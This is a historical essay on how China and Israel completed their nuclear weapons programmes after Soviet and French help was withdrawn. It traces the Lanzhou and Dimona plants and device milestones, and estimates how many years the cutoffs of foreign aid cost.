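The departing Soviet specialists took important blueprints and other materials with them, which was as close as the Soviet Union came to a recall. Even the documents were not all recovered, because some specialists left papers with their Chinese colleagues. Song wrote in his memoirs that some of the experts called the withdrawal a devastating blow and predicted that China would not have a bomb even in twenty years, but China tested one four years after the withdrawal.

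Many plants were half-finished when the Soviet Union withdrew. It had promised help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, and Shen and Xia give several counts of their progress by September 1960.

| State of the projects | Number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 9 |
| Design complete or nearly so | 16 |
| Equipment supply complete or nearly so | 13 |
| Shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials | 9 |

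The categories overlap, so the numbers do not add up to 30. In the 14 projects with unfinished designs, Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

The two routes to fissile material were at different stages. An official Chinese history edited by Li Jue, which Ichikawa quotes, describes the Lanzhou enrichment plant as basically complete. For the plutonium route, workers had only dug and poured the foundations of the production reactor, and nobody had yet decided on the reprocessing plant. Ichikawa thinks this partly explains why China used enriched uranium for its first bomb.

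### How much the Soviet Union had given

Li's 1987 history calls Soviet aid insufficient and attributes the bomb to China's own efforts. But in October 1964, less than two weeks before China's first test, Khrushchev told visiting Japanese politicians that the Soviet Union had given China everything it asked for and kept no secrets. This was untrue, since he had personally decided to withhold the model.

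Ichikawa argues that the official Chinese account understates Soviet aid. Kurchatov's letters show that influential people in the Soviet programme wanted to export more technology, and the equipment list shows that China received a good deal. Li's history does not mention the Soviet diffusion machines but prints a photograph of an "isotope separation apparatus" that closely resembles one. The letters are weaker evidence than the machines because they record what officials proposed in 1954, three years before the weapons accord.

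The two Lius take a middle position. In Cui and Wang's summary, they argue that Soviet technology covered every step of making a bomb but often lacked essential details and equipment, so Chinese scientists had to solve the key problems themselves. Cui and Wang agree and go further, saying the Soviet Union never truly supported a Chinese bomb. That may be right about Khrushchev's wishes, but it is hard to reconcile with the enrichment equipment at Lanzhou.

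Shen and Xia accept that the aid had limits but think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The aid was very large measured by how much of the industry the Soviet Union had helped to plan, equip and staff, but the Chinese deserve most of the credit for making the unfinished plants work and completing the weapon design.

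Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing, later called Moscow's decision to break its promise of the model a "blunder". He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without leverage. He was right about the timing, but Moscow still had leverage in June 1959, because China needed Soviet help with the plants for another year. Moscow gave up that leverage in the summer of 1960.

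It is less certain how much leverage the aid had ever given the Soviet Union. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* recounts that in December 1957, two months after the accord, China publicly backed a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests, and that in October 1960 it rejected Khrushchev's disarmament plans. This suggests that aid had won some support. But Arkhipov recalled that in 1958, when aid was at its height, China had ignored a Soviet request to support a test ban. When asked in 1959 about the spread of nuclear weapons, China replied that it expected the Soviet Union to deliver the equipment it had promised.

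The Soviet Union kept the advantage of knowing exactly where every site in China's nuclear complex was, because it had helped to build the complex. According to the Nuclear Museum, Chinese leaders feared an attack and ordered a new, secret centre for weapon design, with many of its buildings underground.

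## 1960 to 1967: How China finished without Soviet help

When the last Soviet specialists left the Lanzhou enrichment plant on 3 August 1960, the main building was finished and China had received most of the machines. The production reactor at Jiuquan, also in Gansu province, was still only a concrete base. The ministry in charge of the nuclear industry wanted fissile material as soon as possible, so it concentrated on enriched uranium and stopped work on the reactor.

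Lanzhou had got that far because Moscow's refusal in June 1959 to send the model of a bomb had made the plant's managers suspect that the rest of the aid would stop too. That autumn they decided to start installing the main machines before the end of the year, which the Soviet specialists on site considered impossible. Builders finished the main hall on 18 December. The specialists said it was too dirty for the equipment and would need at least another month, so the managers sent in more than 1,400 people, who cleaned it in 24 hours. The first machines went in on 27 December.

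These details come from Li Jue's official history. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service published long extracts in English in *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988). Some scenes, such as a banquet that ends in toasts to Mao Zedong Thought, are hard to take at face value, but the general account fits outside evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, construction was already well advanced when US intelligence first identified the plant in September 1959.

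If the Soviet government had stopped all its aid in June 1959, rather than just its help with weapon design, China would have had a half-built hall and probably fewer machines to put in it.

| Item | What China had in August 1960 | When China had its own |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | A broken promise of Soviet supplies | Small amounts in December 1960 |
| Highly enriched uranium | A nearly complete plant | January 1964 |
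| Diffusion barriers | Probably those in the Soviet machines | Factory production from January 1967 |
| Reactor fuel | Preliminary drawings | October 1965 |
| Production reactor | Foundations and most of the construction drawings | October 1966 |
| Bomb design | Lecture notes and a few figures | Preliminary theoretical design in March 1963 |

### Learning to run Lanzhou

The Soviet Union had refused to take Chinese trainees at its own diffusion plants, so in September 1958 China began building a diffusion laboratory in Beijing, where Soviet experts taught. By the time the experts left, 595 Chinese technicians and managers had what the official history calls a preliminary understanding of the process, but none had ever operated a plant. The departing experts burned some of the technical papers they did not take home. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* describes Chinese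 teams piecing shredded Soviet documents back together. Some workers at Lanzhou thought they could finish construction but would never manage production.

In January 1961 Yuan Chenglong, a vice minister, moved to the plant and had more than 20 teams inspect it. They found 1,395 problems. They also found that the Soviet design was sound and the main equipment was all there, though some important components had never arrived. Factories in 22 cities eventually supplied more than 400,000 instruments and parts.

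Sealing the plant took a long time. Uranium hexafluoride becomes corrosive when it touches water, so workers had to keep the gas in and damp air out along kilometres of pipe with more than 10,000 joints. They replaced over 5,000 valves and repaired more than 10,000 leaks. At the end of 1961 they began start-up trials with ten machines, testing small machines before large ones and single machines before groups.

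They finished installing the equipment in November 1962. By then China had set a goal of testing a bomb in 1964, and the Soviet plan for starting up the plant would have produced weapon material too late. Chinese theorists worked out a different sequence, in which operators would start the machines in nine groups and draw off the first product after the fifth. This would save about half a year. The Beijing laboratory used a short chain of small machines to check whether the product would be pure enough.

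The theorists calculated that the uranium would reach 90 percent enrichment on 14 January 1964. At 11:05 that morning the operators opened the valves and collected it. The official history elsewhere gives July 1964 as the date the plant began operating, which probably means all nine groups.

The Lanzhou plant first produced weapon material three years and five months after the Soviet specialists left. The Chinese staff had Soviet machines and a Soviet plant design, and they taught themselves to operate the machines well enough to replace the Soviet start-up plan with a faster one.

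### The gas and the barriers

The plant was useless without uranium hexafluoride, which the Soviet Union had promised but never sent. While China planned a full-scale factory to make the gas, the ministry assigned two research institutes to set up small, crude production lines. People at the time compared this to "riding a donkey in search of a horse".

The two institutes divided the work. One handled the two intermediate compounds, building its first line in about three months and its second in two. The other, the Institute of Atomic Energy, produced hexafluoride of the required quality in December 1960, four months after the Soviet withdrawal. These lines could supply only part of what Lanzhou needed at start-up, but staff for the real factory trained on them and its designers used data from them.

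The porous barriers were a harder problem. Qian Sanqiang, who directed the Institute of Atomic Energy, organised the first research on them. Scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Fudan University and several ministries, including the Ministry of Textiles, then developed two working types in about two years.

Making barriers in quantity took longer. Builders laid the foundations of a barrier factory in April 1965, and the factory produced its first acceptable batch in January 1967. Lanzhou had been enriching uranium for three years by then, so it presumably started up mainly with barriers that came inside the Soviet machines. China needed its own barriers to keep the plant running and later to expand it, but these barriers probably contributed little to the uranium for the first bomb.

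### The reactor that had to wait

The Soviet Union had delivered only a small part of the equipment to Jiuquan, mostly bulky outer parts. None of the main pumps, heat exchangers or graphite had arrived. Chinese and Soviet engineers had finished 60 to 70 percent of the construction drawings, but the Chinese could not complete the rest without data on the missing equipment.

From January 1961 to April 1963, a group of 98 technicians, workers and managers went through the plant design again. Construction resumed in June 1962 after a stoppage of one year and ten months. The ministry assigned 37 factories to make more than 500 pieces of special equipment. The Shenyang Water Pump Plant, for example, designed an 11-ton stainless steel pump, a type China had expected to import.

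Work on the fuel elements, uranium metal rods in aluminium casings, followed a similar course. The first manufacturing method the Chinese tried was outdated and gave poor results. Engineers developed another from foreign publications and their own experiments, and the factory at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, was making acceptable fuel by October 1965.

The reactor started up on 20 October 1966, six years and two months after the Soviet withdrawal. It then broke down often, with problems including damaged fuel and a corroded, leaking water tank, and did not reach its planned output until 1975.

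Lanzhou and Jiuquan come close to a natural comparison. Both lost their Soviet advisers in the same month, but Jiuquan, which lacked its equipment, took almost twice as long as Lanzhou, which had it. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the missing equipment, because the ministry had given Jiuquan's reactor second priority. The reactor's slow climb to full output also coincided with the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that began in 1966 and disrupted much of Chinese industry and science.

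### The figure that would not match

Soviet advisers had described an atomic bomb to leaders of the ministry and told them a few figures. *Zhou Guangzhao and China's endeavor for nuclear weapons science and technology* (Wu, Wang and He, 2025) reports that the advisers provided none of the equations, parameters or methods a designer needs. This is hard to reconcile with Evgeny Negin's recollection that his group of lecturers had done almost everything. The two accounts may describe different things, since someone can explain how a bomb is put together without explaining how to calculate its behaviour. Both sides also have some reason to stress their own contribution, and Wu and her co-authors work at the institute that grew out of the Chinese theory group.

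When the Chinese designers began work in early 1960, they also learned something from foreign publications and from Soviet plans for the weapons laboratory in Qinghai province, which the Nuclear Museum describes as a replica of Arzamas-16. Such plans show what work the building designers expected to go on inside.

Deng Jiaxian led the theory group, whose members were mostly new graduates. His superiors told him to begin by calculating the Soviet bomb. If his answers matched the Soviet figures, that would show his method was sound.

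The first calculation, in April 1960, took about a month, and one figure was very different from the Soviet one. The group thought its calculation steps were too coarse, so it refined them and repeated the calculation twice. Specialists arriving from other parts of China used different methods to look for the mistake. The staff worked in shifts around the clock on hand-operated and electric desk calculators, and did the whole calculation nine times in all. Their results agreed with one another but not with the Soviet figure.

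Some of the staff wanted to trust their own answer. Peng Huanwu, the deputy director who supervised the theory group from April 1961, insisted that they first find out why the two answers disagreed.

Zhou Guangzhao, a particle physicist who had once been Peng's student, joined the group that May, checked all nine calculations by hand and found no error. He then worked out the most that the bomb's explosives could do and showed that the Soviet figure exceeded it. His proof ended an argument that had lasted more than nine months. A computer at the Academy of Sciences later gave the same results as the hand calculations.

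Wu and her co-authors do not explain where the wrong figure came from. A lecturer may have misremembered it, or a listener may have written it down wrongly, and the Chinese could not check with Arzamas-16 because the Soviets had stopped answering questions. The error took up much of the time of China's few bomb theorists during those nine months, although other work continued and the graduates learned how to do the calculation.

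### People, priorities and famine

Several of the leading designers had trained abroad. Deng took his doctorate at Purdue University in Indiana in 1950 and boarded a ship home nine days after graduating, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China's 'father of 2 bombs' only emerged from the shadows*. Zhou Guangzhao had worked at the joint institute at Dubna since 1957. When Qian Sanqiang travelled there in September 1960 to tell the Chinese staff about the withdrawal, Zhou and several colleagues asked to go home and work on whatever the country needed. Zhou was back in China by February 1961.

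None of these scientists had worked on weapons before. Wu and colleagues report that Zhou later thought China had succeeded quickly partly because the government moved people with a record in basic research into the programme to lead the younger staff. The episode of the nine calculations supports his view. The graduates had done the arithmetic correctly but needed an experienced physicist to prove that the Soviet figure was impossible.

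The programme grew during a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Some employees at the Lanzhou plant thought of going home to farm. The central government and Gansu province gave the plant priority for food, coal and electricity while others in the province were starving. The Qinghai laboratory was being built more than 3,000 metres above sea level, and nearly everything had to come from far away. The laboratory assigned 1,500 people to farming, herding and fishing, and the government sent soybeans, meat and vegetables from other parts of the country.

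The economic crisis also forced the ministry to choose between projects. For example, it removed a nuclear submarine's reactor from its construction plans but kept a small design group together so that work could resume later.

In September 1962 Liu Jie, by then minister, and his colleagues proposed testing a bomb within two years, allowing 21 months for preparations. That November the leadership set up a special commission to carry out the plan. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, with seven vice premiers and seven ministers as the other members, according to Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*.

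The commission could give orders to ministries that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. When construction in Qinghai fell behind, the ministries of railways, communications, electric power and others each took on part of the work. The commission also approved the transfer of more than a hundred experienced engineers and scientists to the bomb programme. It was created after the earlier breakthroughs: the hexafluoride lines, the nine calculations and most of the installation at Lanzhou. Its main contribution was probably to keep the many remaining jobs on the same schedule.

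### Device 596

Deng's group submitted a preliminary theoretical design in March 1963. The designers had chosen the harder of the two known types of atomic bomb, partly because it needed less fissile material. In June 1964 they rehearsed the explosion at full scale with everything except the nuclear material.

Zhang found in earlier work on China's production plants that the Lanzhou enrichment plant produced enough uranium for one bomb within a few months of January 1964. Metalworkers had cast usable uranium parts by the end of April, and technicians finished assembling the device on 19 August. The bomb design and the uranium were ready at about the same time.

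China exploded the bomb on a tower at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang, at 3 p.m. on 16 October 1964. Its designers had planned for a yield of about 20 kilotons. They had named it 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter refusing to send the model.

### The hydrogen bomb

China got much less help with the hydrogen bomb. Zhang writes that under the 1957 accord, China was to receive a sample of a boosted bomb, an atomic bomb that gets some extra energy from fusion. Liu Jie understood that this was not a true hydrogen bomb. He asked the leader of the visiting Soviet experts how the two differed and got no satisfactory answer. He decided that China would have to work out the theory alone and start before it had an atomic bomb.

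In December 1960 the Institute of Atomic Energy set up a small theory group, separate from the weapons institute so that it would not distract the atomic bomb designers. Yu Min, the physicist who later made the decisive breakthrough, joined the next month. The group grew to nearly 40 people.

A second group, under Peng, began work at the weapons institute in 1963. It started from a Soviet design, with some of the data missing, for a boosted bomb. Zhang does not know how Peng obtained the design. China may have received it under the accord, or from Soviet experts who helped plan a fusion fuel factory at Baotou in 1958. Peng's group filled in the missing data, studied the design for about a year and concluded that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

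With no better idea, the designers went back to the incomplete Soviet design in 1965 and spent months calculating larger versions. The work led to a boosted bomb, device 596L, which China tested in May 1966, and the test gave them measurements of how fusion fuel behaved. But the Soviet design had kept them working on the wrong approach.

Chinese researchers also searched foreign publications. Staff borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 and reportedly carried them away in jeeps. After months of reading, they found one relevant sentence, praise for the American physicist Edward Teller's "brilliant idea" with no description of the idea.

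China may have had one other foreign source. According to some accounts, Qian met Klaus Fuchs, the former Los Alamos spy, in East Germany in July 1959. Zhang thinks Fuchs could have influenced one of Yu's early approaches. Even if he did, the designers abandoned that approach in 1965 when they calculated that it would not work.

In September 1965 Yu took more than 50 researchers to Shanghai to use a computer there to improve the boosted bomb. A programmer entered a wrong number and got an impossibly large yield. While tracing the mistake, the group noticed a condition they had underrated. Yu worked out a new two-stage design at the end of October, and the first calculations, on 1 November, gave the results he expected. In December the programme's leaders made his design their main plan and kept the boosted bomb as a backup.

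China tested the principle at reduced power on 28 December 1966. It had planned the full-scale test for October 1967 but brought it forward when Peng suspected that France might succeed first. On 17 June 1967 a bomber dropped a 3.3-megaton hydrogen bomb.

China took two years and two months to get from its first atomic bomb to a working hydrogen bomb design. Britain, which also had to do without its partner's design, took just over five years. Zhang based the Chinese account on memoirs, blogs and other publications, many of which appeared decades later. Zhang has since published a technical history of the whole programme, *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025). Memoirs can make a discovery look neater than it was, but the test dates are not in doubt.

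Yu's group also had a working test site, a steady supply of enriched uranium and people who had just designed an atomic bomb, all of which Deng's group had lacked in 1960. The hydrogen bomb is strong evidence that China could manage without a partner's design knowledge, but its designers still relied on Lanzhou and the fusion fuel factory at Baotou, both of which Soviet experts had helped to plan.

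## 1957 to 1967: France reduces its help and Israel completes Dimona

France withdrew from Dimona much more slowly than the Soviet Union withdrew from China, where it removed all its nuclear specialists in a single summer. In December 1963, a French team was still preparing to hand the reactor over to Israel, three and a half years after President Charles de Gaulle ordered an end to help with the part of the project that mattered most for a bomb.

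The two countries had begun with smaller exchanges. Around 1953 Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, offered the French a method for treating low-grade uranium ore. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the chemist who had worked in Chicago and Montreal, attended the meeting. He said in *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen* (1993) that France agreed to pay about 60 million old francs and received "five or six books" the next day. The Americans published the same method in 1955.

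That year Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, to find out how Israel could build a nuclear programme. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes Peres's approach as buying the most complete package a foreign supplier would sell. The United States would only supply a reactor capable of making plutonium under strict safeguards, meaning inspections to check that nobody used it for weapons. Israel dropped its request for one and concentrated on France.

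Peres and Bergmann met the heads of the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, in September 1956. Goldschmidt recalled that they asked for help developing some kind of nuclear capability and expected that the Americans would then guarantee Israel's existence. The French and Israeli commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor, without a reprocessing plant.

The deal grew after the Suez crisis that autumn. Israel had fought on France's side and then had to withdraw, and Prime Minister Guy Mollet reportedly felt he owed it something. In *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993), Finkelstein, who worked with Goldschmidt on the CEA's foreign relations, added less noble reasons: France was fighting a war in Algeria, the CEA wanted exports, and Mollet meant to charge a very high price. By 1957 the small reactor had become a large one, comparable in size to the first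 reactor at Marcoule.

### A reactor from the government, a plutonium plant from a company

The agreement between the governments covered the reactor. Israel bought the underground reprocessing plant in a separate deal with Saint-Gobain, which had built France's own plant at Marcoule, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020).

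The French state was involved in both deals. Goldschmidt said the CEA gave Saint-Gobain permission and collected a large cash bonus for the know-how. Finkelstein had never seen the contract, but he did not believe anyone could have built the plant without government approval. Because the company's contract was separate, the government could later end its own part while the company carried on.

Some French officials disliked the arrangement from the start. François de Rose, who handled atomic matters at the foreign ministry, called it madness. Francis Perrin, the CEA's scientific head, favoured a reactor but hesitated over the plutonium plant for days or weeks before Goldschmidt got his signature.

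Peres finished the negotiations as the French government was falling. In *A back-dated deal with a toppled French PM*, Ginsburg retells the episode from a biography of Peres. On 30 September 1957 Peres assured the foreign minister, Christian Pineau, that the reactor was for peaceful purposes and that Israel would consult France before using it for anything else. Parliament brought down the government that night. The next morning the defeated prime minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, signed his consent on a paper dated the previous day.

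Ginsburg calls Pineau the deal's main opponent, while Goldschmidt remembered him as entirely in favour. The agreement's date is also uncertain, because Cohen and Burr give 3 October in one passage and 30 October in another. The earlier date fits Ginsburg's account better.

Israel told the Americans that the reactor would produce 24 megawatts. Finkelstein confirmed that the Israelis had asked for a design whose power they could increase and later raised it to 40 megawatts. A Norwegian official was already writing about a 40-megawatt "production reactor" in August 1957. In February 1959, Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water for the reactor, on condition that Israel use the water peacefully. France therefore did not control every material the reactor needed.

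### De Gaulle's order and Peres's compromise

De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and within weeks stopped a secret plan to develop nuclear arms with West Germany and Italy, but he left the Israeli project alone for two more years. Goldschmidt suspected that Jacques Soustelle, the pro-Israeli minister in charge of atomic energy, had kept the project under his own control. In 1960 the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told de Gaulle that France had to stop the plutonium plant.

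The Federation of American Scientists reports that France also demanded that Israel make the project public and accept international inspection. France threatened to withhold the reactor's uranium if Israel refused.

Finkelstein thought de Gaulle reduced France's help because he wanted to make peace in Algeria and needed a gesture towards the Arab governments. De Gaulle may also have believed that no state should share nuclear weapons technology, even with friends, but that does not explain why he waited two years. Goldschmidt thought that de Rose, who had opposed the deal throughout, probably worried about the Arabs, the Americans and the spread of nuclear weapons in general. French diplomats had feared the American reaction since 1957, but American protests cannot have prompted the decision because Washington had not yet discovered the project.

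When Ben-Gurion visited Paris in June 1960, de Gaulle called Israel his friend on the steps of the Élysée Palace but still wanted the plutonium plant stopped. Peres then worked out a compromise with Couve de Murville. Cohen told Finkelstein that the French government would end its assistance and stop supervising the reprocessing plant, while Saint-Gobain could finish some of its contracts. De Gaulle also agreed that France would complete the reactor. According to the Federation of American Scientists, France dropped its demand for inspection, and Israel promised to reveal the reactor and not to make weapons.

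The two French witnesses disagree about what happened next. Goldschmidt believed that equipment deliveries stopped in 1960, with the plutonium plant unfinished, and he did not know how the Israelis had continued. Finkelstein had heard from Ertaud, who ran a company set up for the project, that Paris ordered the company to dismiss all its staff. It did so, and the same day the Israelis started another company and hired the same people to finish the job.

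Finkelstein's story is second-hand, but it fits the outcome better, because someone finished the plant and French sources say Saint-Gobain kept meeting its obligations. Goldschmidt admitted that the project was no longer his department's business by then, and nobody showed him the underground plant when he visited Dimona in 1963. Both men could be partly right if official deliveries stopped while French staff kept working with equipment that had already arrived or that Israel could buy elsewhere.

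### The plutonium that France expected back

American officials began to piece together what Israel was building only after de Gaulle had acted. In late July 1960 an employee of an American company told the embassy in Tel Aviv that French workers were building a 60-megawatt reactor near Beersheba. In September an Israeli official told the ambassador that the site was a textile plant.

In November a member of the CEA flatly denied that the agency was helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The denial was literally true, because Dimona was not meant to generate electricity. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls it a deliberate effort to mislead, but Cohen and Burr later said that the official might not have known about such a closely held secret.

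By December 1960 the Americans had a good idea of what Dimona was for. That month, a joint intelligence committee correctly concluded that the project would include a reprocessing plant, according to *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024). Later American analysts treated the question as open for most of the decade.

On 16 December Couve de Murville admitted to the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, that France had helped build the reactor. He said France would supply the raw materials and receive any plutonium the reactor produced. According to Goldschmidt, Couve de Murville had urged de Gaulle only months earlier to stop a plant that would let Israel extract the plutonium itself. He evidently did not mention that plant to Herter.

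Israel's promise to return the plutonium was a recall written into a contract. Ben-Gurion told the American ambassador in January 1961 that, as far as he knew, the country selling the uranium had made the plutonium's return a condition. Goldschmidt vaguely remembered more complicated terms, under which France lent Israel the first forty tons of uranium and restricted the resulting plutonium to peaceful use, while other uranium was for sale.

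Whatever the exact terms, Israel never sent spent fuel back to France and reprocessed the reactor's core every six months, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. France had a claim to the plutonium but had given up supervising the plant that separated it.

France eventually cut off the uranium. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Cable from the US Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1964) summarises a March 1964 conversation in which a French foreign ministry expert told American diplomats that shipments would remain restricted until Israel agreed to buy only from France, which would give France "some control over the situation". Goldschmidt recalled that, around the same time, the French learned that Israel was secretly trying to buy uranium elsewhere, and they ended all uranium dealings with Israel. They also kept 20 tons that belonged to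 Israel.

This was the most complete cutoff in the affair, but it came after Israel had the reactor. Israel had also secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina, so France could no longer stop the programme by withholding fuel.

### When Israel finished

| Step | Likely date | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor handed over | About January 1964 | An Israeli letter to the US government |
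| Reprocessing plant complete | About 1965 | French sources, through the journalist Pierre Péan |
| Plutonium production begins | 1966 | Péan |
| First devices assembled | May or June 1967 | Testimony published in 2017 |

The reactor's completion date is the most certain. In December 1963 Israel invited American scientists to visit in mid-January, writing that the French group would have handed over the reactor by then. The visitors found most of the site complete or nearly so.

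The dates for the plutonium plant could easily be wrong by a year. They come mainly from Péan's book about the French-Israeli project, although Goldschmidt, who was in a position to judge, called the book 95 percent correct. American records help little because the inspectors never found the plant. After their visit in April 1967, they reported that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, either finished or under construction, although the plant had probably been running for about a year.

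Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In February 1967, however, Israeli sources told the American embassy that the country was six to eight weeks from a bomb. State Department analysts doubted this, but it fits the testimony of a participant, published after his death. He said that Israel had assembled two or three devices as war with its neighbours approached, and had planned to set one off as a demonstration if the country faced destruction.

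A date in 1966 is also possible. American officials calculated in 1964 that the reactor, if run to make as much plutonium as possible, could produce 6 to 12 kilograms by January 1966, enough for up to two test devices. Israel would then have had to separate and shape the plutonium within months of opening the plant.

### How much help came before 1960

One view is that de Gaulle acted too late to matter, because he could not take back what Israel already had. By June 1960 Israel had a plan for the whole complex, including the underground plant, and had been building for more than two years. It had a contract that paid the CEA for know-how. Bergmann had told the Americans in 1958 that Israel was also receiving unpublished French reports and sending students to French nuclear centres.

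The other view is that much of the important help came after 1960. French teams worked on the reactor until about the end of 1963, and Saint-Gobain's plant was not ready until about 1965. A French aviation company also contracted to develop a missile for Israel that could carry a nuclear warhead.

The first view is stronger for plans and training, and the second for construction. But Israel could not make a plutonium bomb without a working reprocessing plant, and it got one with French help about five years after de Gaulle's order. The order therefore ended only part of France's help. The government stopped supervising the most sensitive building on the site while a French company went on building it, so the order may have reduced France's control more than it reduced the help Israel received.

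Israel may have been most independent in weapon design, but the evidence is thin. In November 1960 Herter told the British ambassador that France might be giving Israel the know-how for crude bombs. Goldschmidt said he did not know where the Israelis got their design. He thought de Gaulle had ended contacts between French and Israeli military scientists, and neither he nor Finkelstein knew of any Israelis at the French tests in the Sahara.

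A complete cutoff, especially an early one, might have stopped Israel from completing Dimona. Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had discovered Dimona a year or two sooner, its pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. But Israel might instead have built the reprocessing plant itself. American inspectors thought in 1964 that Israel had no such plant, and estimated that it would need two or three years to build one and make a bomb without outside help.

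## How many years the cutoffs cost, and the programmes that never finished

To say how long a cutoff delayed a bomb, we have to guess when the bomb would have been ready without it. We can base that guess on the programme's original schedule, similar programmes elsewhere or what the participants thought.

Original schedules are a weak guide to how long a cutoff delayed a programme, because governments often wrote them after the cutoff. Britain exploded its bomb in late 1952, as planned, but its planners already knew American engineers would not be helping. Comparisons between programmes can mislead when they differ in funding, in how much others had already published, or in what counts as the start. Participants know the work best, but they also care how they look. Leonard Owen, who helped to design the Windscale piles, thought the McMahon Act had done Britain good. Some of the Soviet experts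 leaving China predicted that China would not have a bomb even in twenty years.

### Britain and France

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, lists 17 dedicated bomb projects, meaning that the government had decided to get the bomb. The United States took three years from that decision to its first successful test, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France six each, and China nine.

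Britain took five years and nine months to build a bomb after ministers decided to do so in January 1947, two years and nine months longer than the Americans had taken. Much of that gap probably had nothing to do with the McMahon Act. The Soviet Union finished in about four years without a partner. It had Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb, but William Penney's own description was about as detailed. A state with that knowledge and no American engineers could therefore finish in about a year longer than the Americans had taken if it gave the bomb top priority. Britain took nearly two years longer than the Soviet Union, and shortages of money and steel and the project's lower priority explain that better than missing American data.

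Britain spent about £108 million on its atomic plants and laboratories between 1946 and 1953. At the exchange rates of the period, this was roughly a fifth of what the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945. Steel was scarce, and Penney's staff was still too small more than a year after the decision, but the United States caused none of these shortages.

The Soviet comparison has a weakness, though. The Americans had to discover what worked, and they funded several methods at once. With full access to Hanford, Britain could have skipped some of that work and perhaps moved faster than the Americans had.

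Another way to estimate the delay is to look at the plutonium supply, since the bomb could not be completed without it. The Windscale separation plant waited ten months for its first irradiated fuel, and better data on the piles might have removed that wait. To save more than ten months, Britain would also have needed an earlier separation plant and faster work from Penney's team. American help at every stage could have made all this possible, so one to two and a half years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay from the whole cutoff.

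France took about as long as Britain. It had no Los Alamos veterans but could use newly published data. French governments did not want a bomb until about 1955, so exclusion from the wartime partnership may not have delayed the French bomb. American engineers could perhaps have solved the technical problems at Marcoule sooner, so the delay could have been up to about two years.

### China's many deadlines

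For China there are several dates to choose from, each for a different goal.

| Date set | Who set it | What was due | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | Mao Zedong | Atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles | 1968 | Both kinds of bomb by June 1967 |
| September 1958 | China and the Soviet Union | Most of the nuclear plants | 1959 or 1960 | 9 of 30 projects complete by September 1960 |
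| June 1959 | Soviet Central Committee | Fissile material | Mid-1961 at the earliest | January 1964 |
| July 1959 | Premier Zhou Enlai | An atomic bomb | 1967 | First test in October 1964 |

Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that China tested its bomb three years ahead of its original target. That matches Zhou's eight-year target, but he set it just after Moscow had refused to send the model bomb, so it already allowed for some loss of help. According to Shen and Xia, the ministry in charge divided Zhou's plan into stages: a breakthrough in three years, mastery of the know-how in five, and bombs in stock in eight. The first test came five years and three months after Zhou spoke, so China was roughly on time by the ministry's plan.

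Mao's ten-year figure is even less useful. He boasted to a military meeting that China could make atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles in ten years, but he gave no date for the first one.

The two Soviet dates are better evidence because they rest on the assumption that help with the plants would continue. China later took nine months to get from its first weapon-grade uranium to a test. If it had produced that uranium in mid-1961, the earliest date the Soviet Central Committee thought possible, it could have tested a bomb in the spring of 1962, two and a half years earlier than it did. The committee had a reason to make the wait sound long, because it was arguing that withholding the model would do little harm. So the true delay could be closer to three years.

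The delay may also have been shorter. Most of the Soviet-aided projects were due by the end of 1960, yet fewer than a third were complete that September. Soviet stalling had caused some of the lateness, but large projects often run late anyway. The famine would have slowed the work even if Soviet advisers had stayed. The Soviet plan for starting up the Lanzhou enrichment plant was also about half a year slower than the plan Chinese theorists later devised. One to three years is therefore a fair range.

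Delays at different stages do not simply add up. China's bomb theorists spent more than nine months on a Soviet figure that turned out to be wrong, but they still had a preliminary design ten months before Lanzhou produced weapon-grade uranium. A Soviet bomb model in 1959 might have saved them a lot of work without bringing the test forward much.

### The years that Soviet aid saved

Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had shortened China's programme by at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports this claim but rejects it, drawing on work by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng. If the claim were true, China would have needed almost 25 years on its own and would have tested its first bomb around 1979. Of the successful projects on Hymans's list, only North Korea's took that long.

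The case against the claim rests partly on promises the Soviet Union did not keep. For example, it supervised the construction of China's research reactor but never handed over the initial designs it had promised. Liu and Liu also concluded that China was still on course to test a bomb in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet departure, which the article dates to June 1959. But that month the Soviet Union only refused to send the model. Its specialists stayed until the summer of 1960, and Lanzhou was still receiving Soviet machines in between. The forecast may show that China could survive the cutoff, but not that it could have managed without the aid.

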